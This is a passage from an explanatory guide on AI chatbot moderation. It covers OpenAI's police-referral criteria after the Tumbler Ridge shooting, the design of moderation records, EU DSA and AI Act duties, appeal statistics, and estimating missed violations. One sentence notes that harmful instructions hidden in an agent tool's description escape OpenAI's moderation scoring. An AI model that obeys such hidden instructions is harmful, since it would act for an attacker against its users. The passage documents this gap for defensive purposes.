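Moderation worked by the usual measures, since the classifier flagged an account that violated the policy, people read the conversations, and OpenAI closed the account. A better classifier wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the disagreement was about which action to take. Banning someone from ChatGPT protects other people only if the person needs ChatGPT to hurt them, and a shooter can act without it.

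The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but that it discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. If the staff had documented the residual risk in June 2025, as MANAGE 1.4 suggests, they would have had to describe someone who might be planning a shooting and whose activity OpenAI could no longer see. An operator should include third parties in that document because the people in danger may never have used ChatGPT.

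A referral might not have prevented the attack. Nobody knows what the police would have done with the conversations, and CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that the ban came more than seven months before the attack. But the employees who wanted to call the police held that view before the attack, so the case for a referral doesn't rest only on hindsight.

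O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, with help from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today.

O'Leary, writing 16 days after the attack, dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI apparently began loosening them after the ban but before the shooting. The looser criteria could help with accounts that were already banned only if someone reviewed those accounts again, and the letter doesn't mention such a review. An operator that changes its referral criteria should review its most serious closed cases again, starting with those in which reviewers disagreed.

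OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, improve its detection of returning users and periodically reassess the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. These are risk treatments in the full sense because they affect how the company will handle people it has not yet dealt with.

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general also wants Canada's Criminal Code amended to provide accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

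### When to tell the police

OpenAI's April 2026 criteria call for a referral when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company says a user might not state the target, means and timing.

"Credible" roughly corresponds to probability in our queue, and "imminent" to urgency. The imminence requirement is the weaker part of the test, because an attack planned for seven months from now could be both likely and terrible without being imminent. In a review queue, low urgency would be a reason to investigate more carefully, because there is time, but under this test it counts against referring the case at all.

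Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes an earlier OpenAI post under which human reviewers could already report someone who posed an imminent threat to others. OpenAI now clearly requires a user to reveal less detail before it refers an account. If it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account, it is presumably also reading "imminent" more broadly than it did in June 2025.

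OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, Constantin reports. The company gave no earlier figure or breakdown, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria led to more referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists far more reports of child sexual exploitation, with 126,597 in the first half of the year. One likely reason for the difference is that an abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, while assessing a violent conversation usually requires guessing what someone will do.

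OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites two news stories, with links. Rijo identifies one as a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other as the case of the Brazilian farmer whom the authorities held for 54 days, then released with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son. The farmer's referral is one of OpenAI's examples of success whether or not he was really planning to kill the boy.

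The best argument for earlier referral is that a killing can't be undone and the operator may be the only one who knows about the plan. The police may be able to find out whether the person owns a gun or has threatened somebody before, which an operator usually can't, but only if they have heard of the person. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) can disclose user data in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, and it received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. But the police have to suspect someone before they can request that person's data.

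Earlier referral also means suspecting more innocent people, because would-be killers are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning an attack. A classifier flags 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 1,000 other people, only one in 100,000 of the remaining users. Reviewers then decide which of the flagged users to refer.

| Referral test | Real planners referred | Innocent users referred | Share of referrals that are right |
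|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Loose | 9 | 150 | 6% |

The loose test flags one more planner, but also 100 more innocent people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. If they make a few discreet checks and close the file, most people would probably accept this. If they hold each suspect for 54 days, those 100 people lose almost 15 years of freedom between them, even though nobody has established that the extra referral would have prevented an attack.

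The loss of privacy begins before any referral, because under either test reviewers read the conversations of 1,000 people who weren't planning anything. A referral then passes some of those conversations to the state. ChatGPT users often write about things they wouldn't tell a friend, so even a brief, polite police inquiry could do real damage.

Some people may also stop asking for help. Someone who keeps imagining hitting their partner, and wants to stop, might tell a chatbot before telling anyone else. The chatbot could encourage them to see a therapist or to leave the house for the night. If they expect it to call the police, they may say nothing, and their partner may be in more danger. This effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record. It depends on what users believe, so it could be large even if referrals are rare.

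Clearer rules might reassure some of these people. Futurism grants that the privacy concerns are real but criticises OpenAI for saying so little about how its system for preventing violence works. The usual worry about publishing more, that dangerous users would learn what to avoid, is a good reason to keep the classifier's thresholds secret. But if OpenAI's policy is not to refer users who describe an unwanted violent thought without any plan to act on it, it could still say so.

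Much of the conflict comes from treating a referral as the only alternative to a ban. When a risk is serious but not urgent, the operator could ask an outside specialist for an opinion, set a date to review the case, or contact someone other than the police. Since July 2026 OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the adult may need support. Neither kind of notification is safe in every case, because the parent or contact may be the intended victim.

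For the Tumbler Ridge account, the disagreement among the reviewers should have been enough to trigger one of these intermediate steps, and probably a referral. That wouldn't justify sending the police every conversation about guns. To set a better threshold for referral, an operator needs to know what happened to the people it referred and, as far as it can find out, to those it decided not to refer. The police may never tell it, and unless somebody asks them and stores the answer with the original case, the operator will choose its next threshold with little more evidence than it had for the last one.

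## What a moderation record contains

The moderation record is the obvious place for an operator to store what it learns about the outcome of a referral. A good record lets someone who wasn't involved work out, a year later, what the system did with a message and why.

### One record, field by field

Suppose a shop manager asks our chatbot how people shoplift without setting off the alarm, and the filter blocks the question by mistake. A full record of this invented case might look like this:

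| Field | Entry | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 November, 14:02:07 | Was the classifier working properly at that moment? |
| Message reference | M-48213 | Which text received these scores? |
| Input or output | Input | Did the user or the chatbot write it? |
| Category scores | Illicit 0.62, violence 0.01 | Would a threshold of 0.7 have let it through? |
| Classifier version | 4.1 | Did flags rise because of an upgrade? |
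| Policy version | 12 | Did the rules allow advice to shopkeepers that day? |
| Threshold in force | 0.5 | Why did a score of 0.62 lead to a block? |
| Action | Blocked | Did the user get an answer? |
| Decided by | Automatic rule | Did a person look at it first? |
| Reason | Advice on theft | Which rule did the message supposedly break? |
| Notice to the user | Shown at 14:02 | Did the user know there was a decision to appeal? |
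| Appeal | 4 November | Did the user object, and how soon? |
| Reversal | 6 November, reviewer 7, "shop manager" | What was the mistake, and who corrected it? |
| Incident link | INC-31 | How many other people did the same fault affect? |

The version fields can resolve disputes about which tool made a mistaken decision. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into people who lost Facebook and Instagram accounts. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Checking the second claim requires a record of which tool made each decision.

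The record needs to include the reason for choosing the threshold. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of a threshold for detecting false statements as a matter of accountability as well as engineering, and want the justification recorded. The same applies to thresholds for harmful content. Without a recorded reason, someone who inherits a threshold of 0.5 can't tell whether a predecessor judged wrongful blocks and misses to be equally bad or never changed the default.

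Operators should record each later action as a new entry instead of overwriting the old ones. Meta restored one influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, and then restored it a second time. A single "status" field would show the account as active, with no record of the earlier actions.

According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company classes warnings under "Provision of the service Suspension", so a reader who saw only the label would think that a warned user had lost access. OpenAI also says that its reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one a user reported. A record should keep both the reported category, which shows what worried the user, and the category the reviewers found, which shows why the company acted.

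### Three real schemas

Real records tend to cover one part of this list well and leave out the rest. The table compares three records: an object in which Salesforce, a business software company, stores safety results; the moderation result that OpenAI returns with a generated answer; and the statement of reasons that platforms must give under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services.

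| Field | Salesforce object | OpenAI result | DSA statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category scores | No | Yes | No |
| Classifier version | No | A general name | No |
| Threshold in force | No | No | No |
| Action | No | No | Yes |
| Automated or human decision | No | No | Yes |
| Reason | No | Harm category | Yes |
| How to appeal | No | No | Yes |

Salesforce's *Gen Ai Content Quality DMO* describes the object as capturing the toxicity score of a model's input and output, but none of its 15 fields is for a score. The nearest is a text field called "IsToxicityDetected". The object also has a creation date and a reference to its source, so an analyst might find the score elsewhere. With this object alone, the analyst could count flags but not test a different threshold.

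OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests using the category scores for logs and audit trails, and the result separates input from output. The classifier in OpenAI's sample is named "omni-moderation-latest", which could stay the same when OpenAI upgrades the underlying model. Scores can shift after an upgrade, so a developer should store the date along with the name. The developer chooses the threshold and the action, so OpenAI can't supply them.

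Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" whenever they remove or restrict content for being illegal or breaking their terms, as quoted in ITIF's *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025). The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to appeal. Platforms must also send each statement to a public database, which has made large studies possible. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) used 439 million statements from eight very large platforms to study automation in moderation. But Article 17 doesn't require a score, so a statement need not show whether a removed post scored 0.51 or 0.99.

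### Which AI services must give reasons

On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation doesn't establish that OpenAI must now explain every block and ban in the EU.

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. The duty to send statements to the database applies to online platforms, which also spread that information to the public. Search engines are a separate category, and lawyers disagree about whether they count as hosts. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists five new duties for ChatGPT's search function: risk assessments, mitigation, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. They take effect in January 2027.

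The designation is based on search, which had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The threshold for designation is 45 million. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the Commission describing ChatGPT as "a hybrid service", and Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.

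The duty to give reasons applies most clearly to the parts of ChatGPT where users publish content for other people, such as the catalogue of custom chatbots and the developer forum. OpenAI's 2025 report covers both, and the company says it reports partly under Article 24, which is for online platforms.

Private chats are harder to classify. ChatGPT stores what users type, which is an argument for treating it as a host. If it is one, OpenAI would owe users reasons for many bans. But Article 17 concerns information the user provided, so users may have no right to a statement of reasons when a filter blocks an answer the chatbot wrote.

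A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is on X (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*). If X removes a Grok image that a user has posted, it presumably has to explain why, as it would for any other post. A shop's customer-service chatbot that neither searches the web nor publishes anything is probably not subject to the database duty.

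### How gaps arise

Even a well-designed moderation record can have empty fields. The simplest cause is a filter that never ran. For example, Google returns no scores when its filters are set to OFF, so the record should read "not checked" instead of 0. Google Cloud's BLOCK_NONE setting lets everything through but still returns scores. It would suit an operator that wants to measure before it blocks, but Google doesn't offer it to every customer.

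When Google's filter blocks an answer, it clears the text, so the operator may have a score of 0.95 for dangerous content but no text for a reviewer to read. Google returns a reason when it blocks a prompt and an empty field when it doesn't, so the operator can't see how close an allowed prompt came to being blocked. Google doesn't update the configurable filter for a model it has already released, so the operator can identify the classifier version by recording the exact model version.

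Safety scores alone don't show whether the model refused a request. Suppose a thief asks a chatbot how to beat an alarm, the input check passes the question, and the chatbot declines in its own words. The output check passes the refusal too, so the record contains two low scores and a delivered response. It would contain the same entries if the chatbot had explained how to beat the alarm and the output check had missed it. The operator can distinguish these cases only if it also records whether the model answered or declined.

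When an AI agent uses other software as a tool, OpenAI's moderation covers what the agent sends to the tool and what the tool returns, if these appear in the conversation. It doesn't cover the tool's name or description, so the record would contain no score for a harmful instruction hidden in the description.

Many chatbots also depend on several companies. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the provider of a model from the integrator that builds an application on it and the deployer that puts it to use. They find that deployments routinely lack a traceable record of how an output was produced. Our operator might use OpenAI's classifier, Anthropic's model and its own account system, each with its own reference numbers.

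Matching the three logs by time would be unreliable. If the 10 million messages in our example arrive evenly over a month, the chatbot receives about four every second. If the clocks disagree by up to a second in either direction, each score could belong to any of about eight messages. Matching the text would help, unless one supplier had deleted it or several users had typed the same thing. The operator can avoid the problem by giving each message its own reference on arrival and storing every supplier's reference next to it.

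### Appeals and reversals as evidence of error

An appeal gives the operator a second look at a decision, often with facts the classifier lacked, such as the user's job. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 says that most users who lose their accounts can appeal and that a person reviews the appeal. A reversal is therefore some of the best evidence an operator has that a particular decision was wrong, though it is much weaker evidence of how many decisions were wrong.

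Suppose an operator bans 10,000 accounts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Twenty percent of the wrongly banned users appeal, compared with 2% of the others. On appeal, reviewers reverse 80% of the mistaken bans and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Mistaken bans | Correct bans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Reversals | 160 | 9 | 169 |

Reviewers reverse 44% of the bans that users appeal, which is 1.7% of all bans. Neither figure is close to the true error rate, which is 10%. If the operator halved the number of appeals by making the appeal form harder to find, reversals would also halve, but the number of mistaken bans would stay the same.

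The operator could get a better estimate by reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed. In this example, about 8.3% of those bans are mistaken. Reviewers who judged a sample of 400 correctly would find about 33 mistaken bans, which would put the rate somewhere between 6% and 11%.

A sample of bans excludes the violations that the classifier missed, and a user who got help with a theft won't appeal. An operator that adjusted its classifier in response to appeals could therefore keep loosening it for years without seeing evidence that it had gone too far.

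Real figures are hard to interpret for the same reasons. NEWS.am's *Discord blocks over 28 million accounts in 3 months* reports that in an older quarter, Discord, a chat platform, received 122,714 appeals and restored 733 accounts, or 0.6% of appeals. The article also reports that Discord had blocked 767,363 accounts for policy violations and another 27.7 million for spam. The low reversal rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that the reviewers rarely changed their minds.

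In July 2026 Discord admitted that a bug had banned users after its software wrongly matched their harmless images with known harmful material. The images included chessboards and screenshots of Minecraft. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord expects such false positives, so the system should only have paused a user's uploads while a person checked the image. The bug caused it to ban the account instead, and the ban stayed in place after staff had cleared the user. Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until early July, and 200 more over one weekend. It has since restored them all.

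The reviewers had apparently made the right decision each time. A daily search for accounts that staff had cleared but that were still banned should have returned nothing. In this case, the results would have grown by an average of more than 100 accounts a day. Such a search is only possible if the record links the review to the ban. According to *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026), the problem finally got the company's attention after the 200 bans in one weekend.

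Public reports of the bug differ on this point. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) describes the bans as bypassing human review, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) follows Discord in describing cleared accounts that the system failed to restore. Discord might need to hire reviewers if the first version is right, or fix the software if the second is. If it attached the same incident number to all 8,400 records, it could check which version was true of each account.

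A reversal can also happen for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group, over alleged child exploitation material. Hackers had taken over the accounts, so the classifier may have been right about the content even though Rodney had done nothing wrong. Constantin reports that Rodney made no progress until the New York Times intervened. Another user, who ran a teaching business with nearly a million followers, appealed and was refused any further review. A user without an audience or a journalist's help probably has less chance of a reversal, however strong the case.

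Users can also appeal moderation decisions to outside bodies. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received 24,000 disputes between users and social media platforms from April 2025 to March 2026, about half of them within its remit, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. Platforms themselves have reversed almost 50 million of their decisions since the DSA began, according to Hayes Solicitors' *Digital Services Act Enters Enforcement Phase and New Compliance Pressures Emerge*.

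Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the centre may decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content. RTÉ reports that such defaults made up the vast majority of decisions in one set of disputes from Ireland. Because these decisions result from the platforms' failure to cooperate, they can't be used to judge whether the original moderation decisions were right. A record should therefore give the reason for each reversal, with separate codes for a classifier's mistake, a reviewer's mistake, a hijacked account, a software fault and a default.

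### How long to keep private messages

Checking any of these decisions usually requires the original message, and flagged messages include some of the most private things people write, such as accounts of abuse, addiction or thoughts of suicide. Others, including governments, can also demand these messages. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026, and 620 for other data.

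Deleting the text protects users, but it prevents the operator from running a new classifier on old messages, asking a second reviewer to check the first, or applying new rules to old cases. The ban in the Tumbler Ridge case came more than seven months before the attack, so a company that deleted flagged conversations after six months would no longer have had them to review when the attack occurred.

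Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years, but this doesn't cover violations that its systems never flag. Microsoft stores no chats for content filtering, so an Azure customer that wants to review what was blocked has to keep its own copies.

An operator can do some of the checking before it deletes anything. When it upgrades a classifier, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and keep both sets of scores. It can also have people label a random sample of flagged and unflagged messages within 30 days, then keep the labels without the text. These records would be enough to estimate error rates, but they wouldn't help a user who appealed after 30 days or an auditor who doubted the labels. The operator should therefore keep the text longer for bans and referrals than for blocked insults.

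The EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically (Article 12) and their providers to keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Article 19). Many systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness are high-risk. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't, but a company that used the same model to rank applicants could fall under the rules.

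These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Some recent work, including the review by Chaturvedi and colleagues, still gives the original date of August 2026. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A software company's founder argues in Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty* that the postponement didn't change the logging duties themselves.

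Article 12 of the EU AI Act mostly describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring the system after its release. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A recruitment service could therefore probably comply without keeping the text of any conversation, and EU data protection law gives it a reason to delete that text, because it forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. Without the text, nobody could check the service's six months of scores against the conversations.

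## Rates, counts and public reports drawn from moderation records

The easiest figure to get from moderation records is a count, such as the number of messages a filter blocked last month. Suppose the filter in our 10-million-message example blocks everything it flags, for a total of 108,900 messages. A higher total the next month could have several causes.

| What changed | Messages blocked | Violations missed |
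|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 108,900 | 1,000 |
| Twice as many users | 217,800 | 2,000 |
| Twice the share of violating messages | 117,800 | 2,000 |
| Lower threshold (95% recall, 2% false-positive rate) | 209,300 | 500 |
| Better classifier (99% recall) | 109,800 | 100 |

The count rises after all four changes, but the number of missed violations rises after two of them and falls after the other two. Doubling the number of users gives almost the same count as lowering the threshold, but leaves four times as many violations undetected. The better classifier removes 90% of the misses but barely raises the count. An upgrade that reduces false positives rather than misses lowers the count.

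### Five rates and their denominators

A rate is more informative than a count, provided the operator states what it divided by.

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Value in our examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged messages | All messages the filter checked | 1.089% |
| Prevalence | Violating messages, flagged or not | All messages | 0.1% |
| Miss rate | Violating messages the filter didn't flag | All violating messages | 10% |
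| Reversal rate | Actions the operator reversed | All actions, or only those that users appealed | 1.7% or 44% of bans |
| Time to action | Hours from a message or report to the action, usually as a median | Cases in which the operator acted | Varies |

Changing the denominator can make the same mistakes look trivial. A filter that misses 1,000 of 10,000 violations misses 10% of them. If it let through 9.89 million messages in total, its operator could truthfully report that about 0.01% of delivered messages broke the rules.

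"Accuracy" is even less clear. TikTok (2025) reported removing about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of that year with an accuracy rate of 99.2%. If accuracy means the share of removals that were correct, TikTok wrongly removed about 220,000 items. If it means the share of all decisions that were correct, the rate could be high even if TikTok missed a great many violations, just as a filter that flagged nothing in our example would be 99.9% accurate.

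Time to action leaves out the cases in which nobody acted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's web form to report harmful ChatGPT answers. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, only one report got a response. If OpenAI had answered that one within an hour, its median response time for the test would have been under an hour. The test was small and used one account, but a median calculated from thousands of reports would leave out unanswered ones in the same way.

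Averages over several categories can also mislead. In its 2025 report under the EU's DSA, OpenAI calculates the median time for a broad category as the median of its subcategories' medians, without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose two subcategories with ten reports each have medians of one and two hours, and a third with 10,000 reports has a median of 90 hours. The published figure would be two hours, even though nearly all the reports were in the subcategory with the 90-hour median.

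### From flag rate to prevalence

An operator knows its flag rate exactly, but it usually wants to know the prevalence. Flags come from two sources, violating messages that the filter catches and harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so:

flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

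Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With our figures, it gives the right answer:

(0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose the true false-positive rate is 0.9%, but the operator still assumes 1%. The flag rate falls to 0.9891%, and the formula gives:

(0.009891 − 0.01) / 0.89 ≈ −0.00012

The operator's estimate would be about −1,200 violating messages, which is impossible. If the true rate were 1.1% instead, the estimate would be 0.21%, more than twice the real prevalence. That error would be harder to notice because 0.21% is a plausible figure.

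The formula works much better when violations are common. If 20% of messages violated the policy, the same mistake about the false-positive rate would give an estimate of 19.9%. When only 0.1% violate it, nearly all the flags are false, and a small error in estimating the number of false flags is enough to obscure the real ones.

Measuring the false-positive rate more precisely is rarely practical. To estimate prevalence to within a tenth of its true value with 95% confidence, the operator in our example would have to know the false-positive rate to within about 0.009 percentage points. That would take nearly 5 million labelled harmless messages, about half of the month's traffic.

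### Reading the messages the filter let through

A better method is to have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. In a sample of 1,000 flagged messages, reviewers should find about 83 violations, which gives an estimate of about 9,000 violations among all 108,900 flagged messages, give or take 1,900.

The unflagged messages are harder because violations among them are so rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 and find one violation. The estimated number of misses is:

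(1 / 10,000) × 9,891,100 ≈ 990

This estimate is very close to the true figure of 1,000, but it is based on only one violation, so the 95% range runs from roughly 25 to 5,500. If we take the 9,000 caught violations as given, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 38%. Prevalence is less uncertain, between 0.09% and 0.15%, because most violations are in the flagged group. An operator could therefore estimate fairly well how much abuse its users send while having almost no idea how much of it the filter misses.

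More than a third of samples this size would contain no violations at all. An operator with such a sample might announce that its filter missed nothing, even though the sample would be consistent with almost 3,000 misses. Labelling 100,000 messages and finding ten violations would narrow the range to between about 470 and 1,800 misses. Reading that many messages at 30 seconds each would take about 830 hours.

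Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here than elsewhere. If they wrongly label one harmless message in 1,000 as a violation, a sample of 10,000 will produce about ten false violations along with the real one, raising the estimate from 990 misses to about 10,900. The operator can avoid most of this error by having a second person check every violation the first one finds, which here means rereading only 11 messages.

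Sampling some messages more heavily can save work. Suppose 100,000 of the unflagged messages scored just below the threshold, and these contain 800 of the 1,000 misses. A sample of 5,000 from this group would turn up about 40 violations, enough to estimate the group's total at between about 570 and 1,090. But a disguised request may score close to 0 and fall outside this group. Another 5,000 messages sampled from the remaining 9.8 million would probably contain none of the other 200 misses, and the operator couldn't rule out several thousand misses there.

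Nearly everyone whose messages end up in such a sample has done nothing to attract attention. An operator can remove names and account details before anyone reads the messages, but some messages will still identify the writer. This loss of privacy is a good reason to take one well-designed sample every few months instead of reading unflagged messages all the time.

### What companies publish

None of the main public figures from AI companies includes an estimate of missed violations with a range.

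| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Method | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bans | Accounts banned in six months | None | Detection and monitoring by its Safeguards Team | Total accounts, reasons for bans |
| Anthropic's overturned bans | Successful appeals | Appeals, published separately | Review on request | Mistaken bans that nobody appealed |
| Reports of child abuse material | Reports or pieces of content | None | Digital fingerprints, classifiers and other detection | Uploads checked, users involved, false positives |
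| OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning | Users whose chats contain explicit signs | Users active in a given week | Detection in live traffic | Error rates, range |
| OpenAI's Community Safety Report | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | First edition due in early 2027 |

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The next table adds earlier figures from the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The two percentages are calculated from the company's rounded counts.

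| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. It may have had many more users, detected more violations or changed what it bans people for. In August 2025 the company described its enforcement as covering Usage Policy violations. By January 2026 its description also covered violations of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. The count now includes people banned for using Claude from an unsupported country as well as people banned for trying to build a weapon.

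Another possibility is that somebody opened millions of fake accounts in bulk. The appeals are weak evidence against this. People who run such accounts presumably appeal less often than ordinary users, but the rate of appeals per ban hardly changed, from 3.6% in late 2025 to 3.5% in early 2026.

The share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. This suggests that a larger proportion of the recent bans were mistakes, although reviewers may have become more lenient. The counts also don't match exactly, since a user may file an appeal in June that Anthropic decides in July. A count of bans by reason, or a review of a few hundred bans that nobody appealed, would settle much of this uncertainty.

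### Reports of child abuse material

US law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they become aware of it. Using NCMEC's list of digital fingerprints, or hashes, to look for it is voluntary. A company that searches harder will therefore report more, even if its users upload no more CSAM than other companies' users.

OpenAI made 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and lists 126,597 for the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. The company says that it may report the same user or image more than once, and that its total includes supplementary reports on especially serious cases. The number of people involved could therefore be much smaller than the number of reports, and could have grown at a different rate.

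Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, about an eighth of OpenAI's total. The difference could reflect how many people use each service, how many upload images, or how each company searches. Anthropic's total includes 12,614 matches with known images, 2,018 reports of new material that a classifier found, and 193 reports of other exploitation, such as grooming. The remaining 254 reports are unexplained. For the previous six months, Anthropic gave only the number of pieces of content, 5,005. One report can contain several pieces, so a reader can't tell exactly how much reporting grew.

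A bare count can badly mislead people, as Amazon's figures show. In July 2025 The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon later told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon had been scanning its model training data and reporting matches with known images. At least 78% of the "AI-related" reports therefore involved no AI-generated abuse material.

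Many of Amazon's reports may not have involved abuse material. The company said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced a high percentage of false positives. NCMEC couldn't check the reports for false positives because they included neither the files nor their hashes. Even so, the number of reports was much higher than in 2024, when Amazon and all its subsidiaries made 64,195 over the whole year, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

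The problem came partly from NCMEC's form, which had a single checkbox for "Generative AI". Companies ticked it whether they were reporting a new AI-generated image, a written request for one, or an old photograph in a training set. Pfefferkorn notes that the press release for a US Senate bill repeated the mistaken claim that AI-generated material was growing at an alarming rate. NCMEC replied that it was modernising its reporting system, but that its data could only be as good as the information companies chose to send.

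The total for 2025 still depends heavily on what one counts. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million reports with some connection to generative AI, more than 1.1 million of them from Amazon. It also gives more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made material. Elsewhere, NCMEC gives a figure of just over 7,000 for a narrower group, users who generated or possessed such material. Another version of that page gives a total of more than 400,000 for the year, apparently because it leaves out Amazon. All of these figures could be correct, but the largest is about 200 times the smallest, and somebody who wanted to alarm the public could choose the largest.

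NCMEC also names 12 companies, including Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies and X.AI, for which more than half of the 2025 reports lacked enough information to identify where the offence occurred. It says Amazon and X.AI improved in early 2026. The share of reports that police can act on is a much better measure of how much a company helps than the number of reports it sends, and Amazon could have raised that share by sending fewer reports.

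### OpenAI's estimates of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 people per 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure is better than a count of bans because it has a clear denominator and concerns the users' situation rather than the company's response.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This is lower than the figure for users, even though it covers a wider range of signs, probably because people in distress also write many messages about other things. The two figures are not interchangeable, because a company that switched from reporting users to reporting messages could appear to have cut the problem by two-thirds.

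A weekly rate isn't enough to calculate a yearly one either. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly rate would also be about 0.15%. If they were different people each week, and the user base stayed the same, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The true rate is presumably between the two, and where it falls matters a great deal for planning support services.

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates considerably, and that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases. It doesn't publish the error rates or explain whether it corrected for them. If 0.15% were the raw flag rate and recall were 80%, a false-positive rate of 0.05% would mean a true share of about 0.125%. A false-positive rate of 0.10% would mean a true share of about 0.063%, about half as many people.

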